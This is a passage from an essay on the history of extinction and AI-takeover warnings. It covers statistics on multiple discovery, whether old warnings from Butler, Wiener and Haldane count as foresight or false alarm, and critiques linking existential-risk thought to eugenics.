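The best-known list for testing this is the 148 cases that the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published in 1922, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, describes how they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. They found five men credited with the steamboat and at least six who claimed to have applied electricity to the railway. They asked, given railways and electric motors, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

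Merton later collected 261 cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. Price's orchard model predicts 184, 61 and 15 for every thousand ideas, which is close. The match is worse for discoveries with six or more claimants, since Merton found several and the model predicts fewer than one. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a set of summaries of his own papers, the psychologist Dean Simonton reports that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. In a later study of 579 multiples, he compared genius, the spirit of the age and chance as explanations, and chance did best.

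Contrary to Ogburn and Thomas, Simonton concluded that if the model is right, no particular discovery was inevitable, because people miss a large share of the ideas within their reach. He also thought that the lists greatly undercount multiples, especially those with only two or three discoverers.

These conclusions go well beyond the data. A list of multiples includes only ideas that at least two people found, so a good fit shows only that a model correctly predicts the proportions found by two, three and four people. The share of ideas that nobody found is an extrapolation. Models with different assumptions about how discoverers learn of each other's work can give the same proportions for two and three discoverers but different estimates of that share.

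The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that the lists show only that multiples can happen, because nobody also collected all the discoveries that one person made alone. He prefers studies that come closer to counting every discovery. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5 per cent. A study of protein structures found that separate teams had worked on the same one in 2.9 per cent of cases. Disputes at the American patent office over who invented something first suggest a rate of only about 0.02 per cent.

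The rate is much higher for famous inventions. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, an essay that (Roughly) Daily (2025) credits to Brian Potter, covers about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. Potter found that more than one person had described or tried to build 105 of them, and that more than one had succeeded or nearly succeeded with 72. If the Poisson model is roughly right, those 72 cases imply an average of about 0.9 finders per invention, while Clancy's 2 to 3 per cent implies about 0.05. Part of the difference is that important problems attract more people. Clancy agrees that ideas people expect to be important are more often found twice.

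Potter admits that the weakest part of any such count is deciding whether inventors worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after examining a sample of Goodyear's. Potter generally accepted historians' judgements that two efforts were independent. Ogburn and Thomas's six electric railway inventors had only claimed to be independent. The Poisson model assumes that discoverers work separately, and *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a blog post about mathematical proofs, notes that this assumption was much more realistic before email and the internet.

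Warnings of extinction concern something important, so several independent authors are roughly what we should expect from these figures, whether or not the danger is real. Two authors reaching the same idea also does not show that someone was bound to find it. Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an ordinary idea stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody else will publish it in the next twenty years. An early author may therefore have brought an idea forward by decades, as long as somebody read it.

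### Foresight or false alarm?

People draw opposite lessons from the age of these warnings. Some admire a writer for seeing the danger before anyone had built the machine, as the technology press did when it wrote about Butler's letter. Others conclude that a warning repeated for so long is probably wrong.

In a 2011 online discussion, a reader who had come across the 1847 joke about calculating machines with "ideas beyond the ken of mortal mind" argued that people who thought the singularity imminent were probably far off if someone had predicted it 150 years earlier. Someone replied that an idea that fails to come true in ten years may still come true in 170. The Wright brothers were right to expect to fly, even though people who expected it four centuries ago were wrong.

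Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old alarms about new technology, applies the same scepticism to Wiener. In an article reprinted by Freethink, it remarks that his prophecies, like Butler's, didn't come true, "but this time — like last time — it is different". The joke is fair in one respect, because Wiener admitted in his 1959 speech that Butler's predictions hadn't come true but argued that machines had since advanced so far that the danger was now real.

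An old warning counts as foresight only if its author meant it and was right for the right reason. By this test the biologist J. B. S. Haldane did better than Butler. Harper (2024), in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, quotes him writing in 1925 that if people could use the forces inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save humanity from "complete and peremptory annihilation". He named the energy source twenty years before the first bomb, but humanity has survived the bomb for eighty years, so the outcome he feared remains unconfirmed. Judging foresight also requires counting the wrong predictions. Good guessed that the explosion in science would come in 1978, a date that admirers of his idea seldom quote.

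The false-alarm argument requires a forecast that has failed, as Good's date has. Butler wrote that machines would overtake us "in the course of ages", and 163 years may not be long enough to test that. Wiener's main claim was conditional. He said the catastrophe would come nearer as machines became more capable.

Survival is also a poor test of warnings about extinction, since nobody would be left to record that one had been correct. Warnings about loss of control are easier to test, because people could survive a takeover and notice it. If the risk of a takeover had been 1 in 1,000 every year since 1863, there would still be an 85 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 1 in 100, the chance would be 19 per cent. The absence of a takeover is therefore good evidence against a high yearly risk but very weak evidence against a low one. If the danger depends on machines that nobody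 could build until recently, the years before then provide almost no evidence about it.

A warning may also fail to come true because people acted on it. Harper points out that countries signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned chemical and biological weapons in war, less than a year after Churchill wrote of gas warfare that only the first chapter of a terrible book had been written. Armies did not use poison gas on European battlefields in the Second World War. There is no evidence that Churchill's essay helped bring about the protocol, but anyone who calls his fear of gas a false alarm has to consider whether the treaty prevented what he feared.

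Harper, a scholar of environmental studies, thinks fears of extinction come in brief, intense panics when science and politics change quickly. The 1920s are his main example. Besides Churchill and Haldane, he cites H. G. Wells, who expected new wars to end in "complete extinction" or something close to it, and Makoto Nishimura, a Japanese biology professor. After *R.U.R.* opened in Tokyo in 1923, Nishimura set out to build benevolent robots that would protect people from malevolent ones.

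Harper doesn't treat this as a debunking, though readers could. He says that some earlier fears rested on bad science, but that nuclear fears in the Cold War were responses to real threats and that the problems of the 2020s are new. He objects to the certainty in a panic, which in his sense involves a conviction that humanity is too selfish and violent to save itself, because it excuses people from trying. That is a reasonable complaint about Huzar, who thought his planetary board could only delay the end. It fits Churchill less well, since Churchill closed his essay by urging everyone to support the League of Nations.

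In Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (October 2023), the philosopher Émile Torres describes the history as an escalation through a few abrupt shifts, each of which followed a scientific discovery or a new weapon. In the 1850s the second law of thermodynamics implied that the Sun would burn out and the Earth would freeze. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was two and a half times as powerful as expected and spread radioactive particles around the world. Around 1990 the discovery of a giant crater in Mexico convinced scientists that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. On this account people have become more afraid because they have learned more, so earlier fears don't discredit later ones.

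Torres overstates the contrast by writing that before Castle Bravo "almost no one worried about near-term self-extinction". Harper's writers of the 1920s did, and Einstein and Szilard both warned of it in broadcasts in February 1950. But the broader point is sound. Whether an old warning discredits a new one depends on whether both rest on the same reasons. Dismissing Hinton because Butler was wrong would make sense only if Hinton relied on Butler's argument, and he doesn't. Butler reasoned from the history of clocks and steam engines, while Hinton reasons from the way copies of a neural network share what they learn.

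### Credit and ancestry

Fairness is a simpler reason to care who was first. Writers who use someone's work should acknowledge that person, even if the person is dead. This obligation is narrower than admirers of neglected authors sometimes suggest. Kulveit and colleagues have no duty to credit Butler if they didn't take their argument from him, and Vinge can't have been obliged to cite an article by Good that he may never have seen. But neglected authors can fairly expect historians to get the record right.

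An accurate record also includes the parts that embarrass a modern field. In *Elites Against Extinction*, Harper (2021) reviewed Moynihan's book *X-Risk* and complained that it never used the word "eugenics". Eugenics was the movement, founded by Francis Galton, that sought to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Harper argues that its British followers were among those most preoccupied with human extinction between the wars.

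In *Daedalus* (1923), Haldane imagined a future in which growing embryos outside the womb had saved civilisation from "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". The philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, who warned that humanity might ruin itself with its own knowledge, looked to eugenics as a safeguard. In a lecture in 1936, the biologist Julian Huxley said that without eugenics humanity would "gradually destroy itself". According to Harper, Moynihan described Haldane's programme only as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution".

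Harper calls the omission "obviously intentional", but intent is harder to show than the omission itself. Butler also assumed intent in the case of Darwin's preface, when Darwin had forgotten. Moynihan's timeline records that people worried more about degeneration after Darwin. This was the eugenicists' great fear, so he did not pass over the subject altogether.

Harper calls the aims of existential risk researchers laudable and doesn't accuse them of wanting what the eugenicists wanted. He also notes that Haldane opposed imperialism and that Huxley spoke out against the Nazis' programme, but he argues that decent motives didn't protect those men from bad ideas about whose survival mattered. Torres has gone much further, writing in *Current Affairs* in 2021 that Bostrom's philosophy "contains all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe", a claim Harper finds hyperbolic. In a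 2024 article with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres argued that the movements behind the pursuit of human-level AI, including Bostrom's, descend from twentieth-century eugenics.

One reply is that an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. Haldane was a eugenicist, but he was right that atomic energy would make terrible weapons. Another is that a claim that one idea descends from another needs evidence, as Skinner said of claims of influence. Most of Harper's case is that both groups treated Darwin as a turning point and wanted to secure the distant future, but so did many people who had no interest in eugenics.

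These replies defend the warnings better than they defend the histories. A historian who presents Haldane as a forerunner claims a connection with him, and can't then leave out the unwelcome half of his thinking. There is also some direct continuity. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that more intelligent people would have fewer children until the species declined. Haldane had the same worry in 1923. Bostrom thought it unimportant, because intelligence test scores had been rising and he expected genetic technology to arrive long before evolution could have much effect. He gave a different answer to the eugenicists' question, which a reader can see only by knowing who asked it first.
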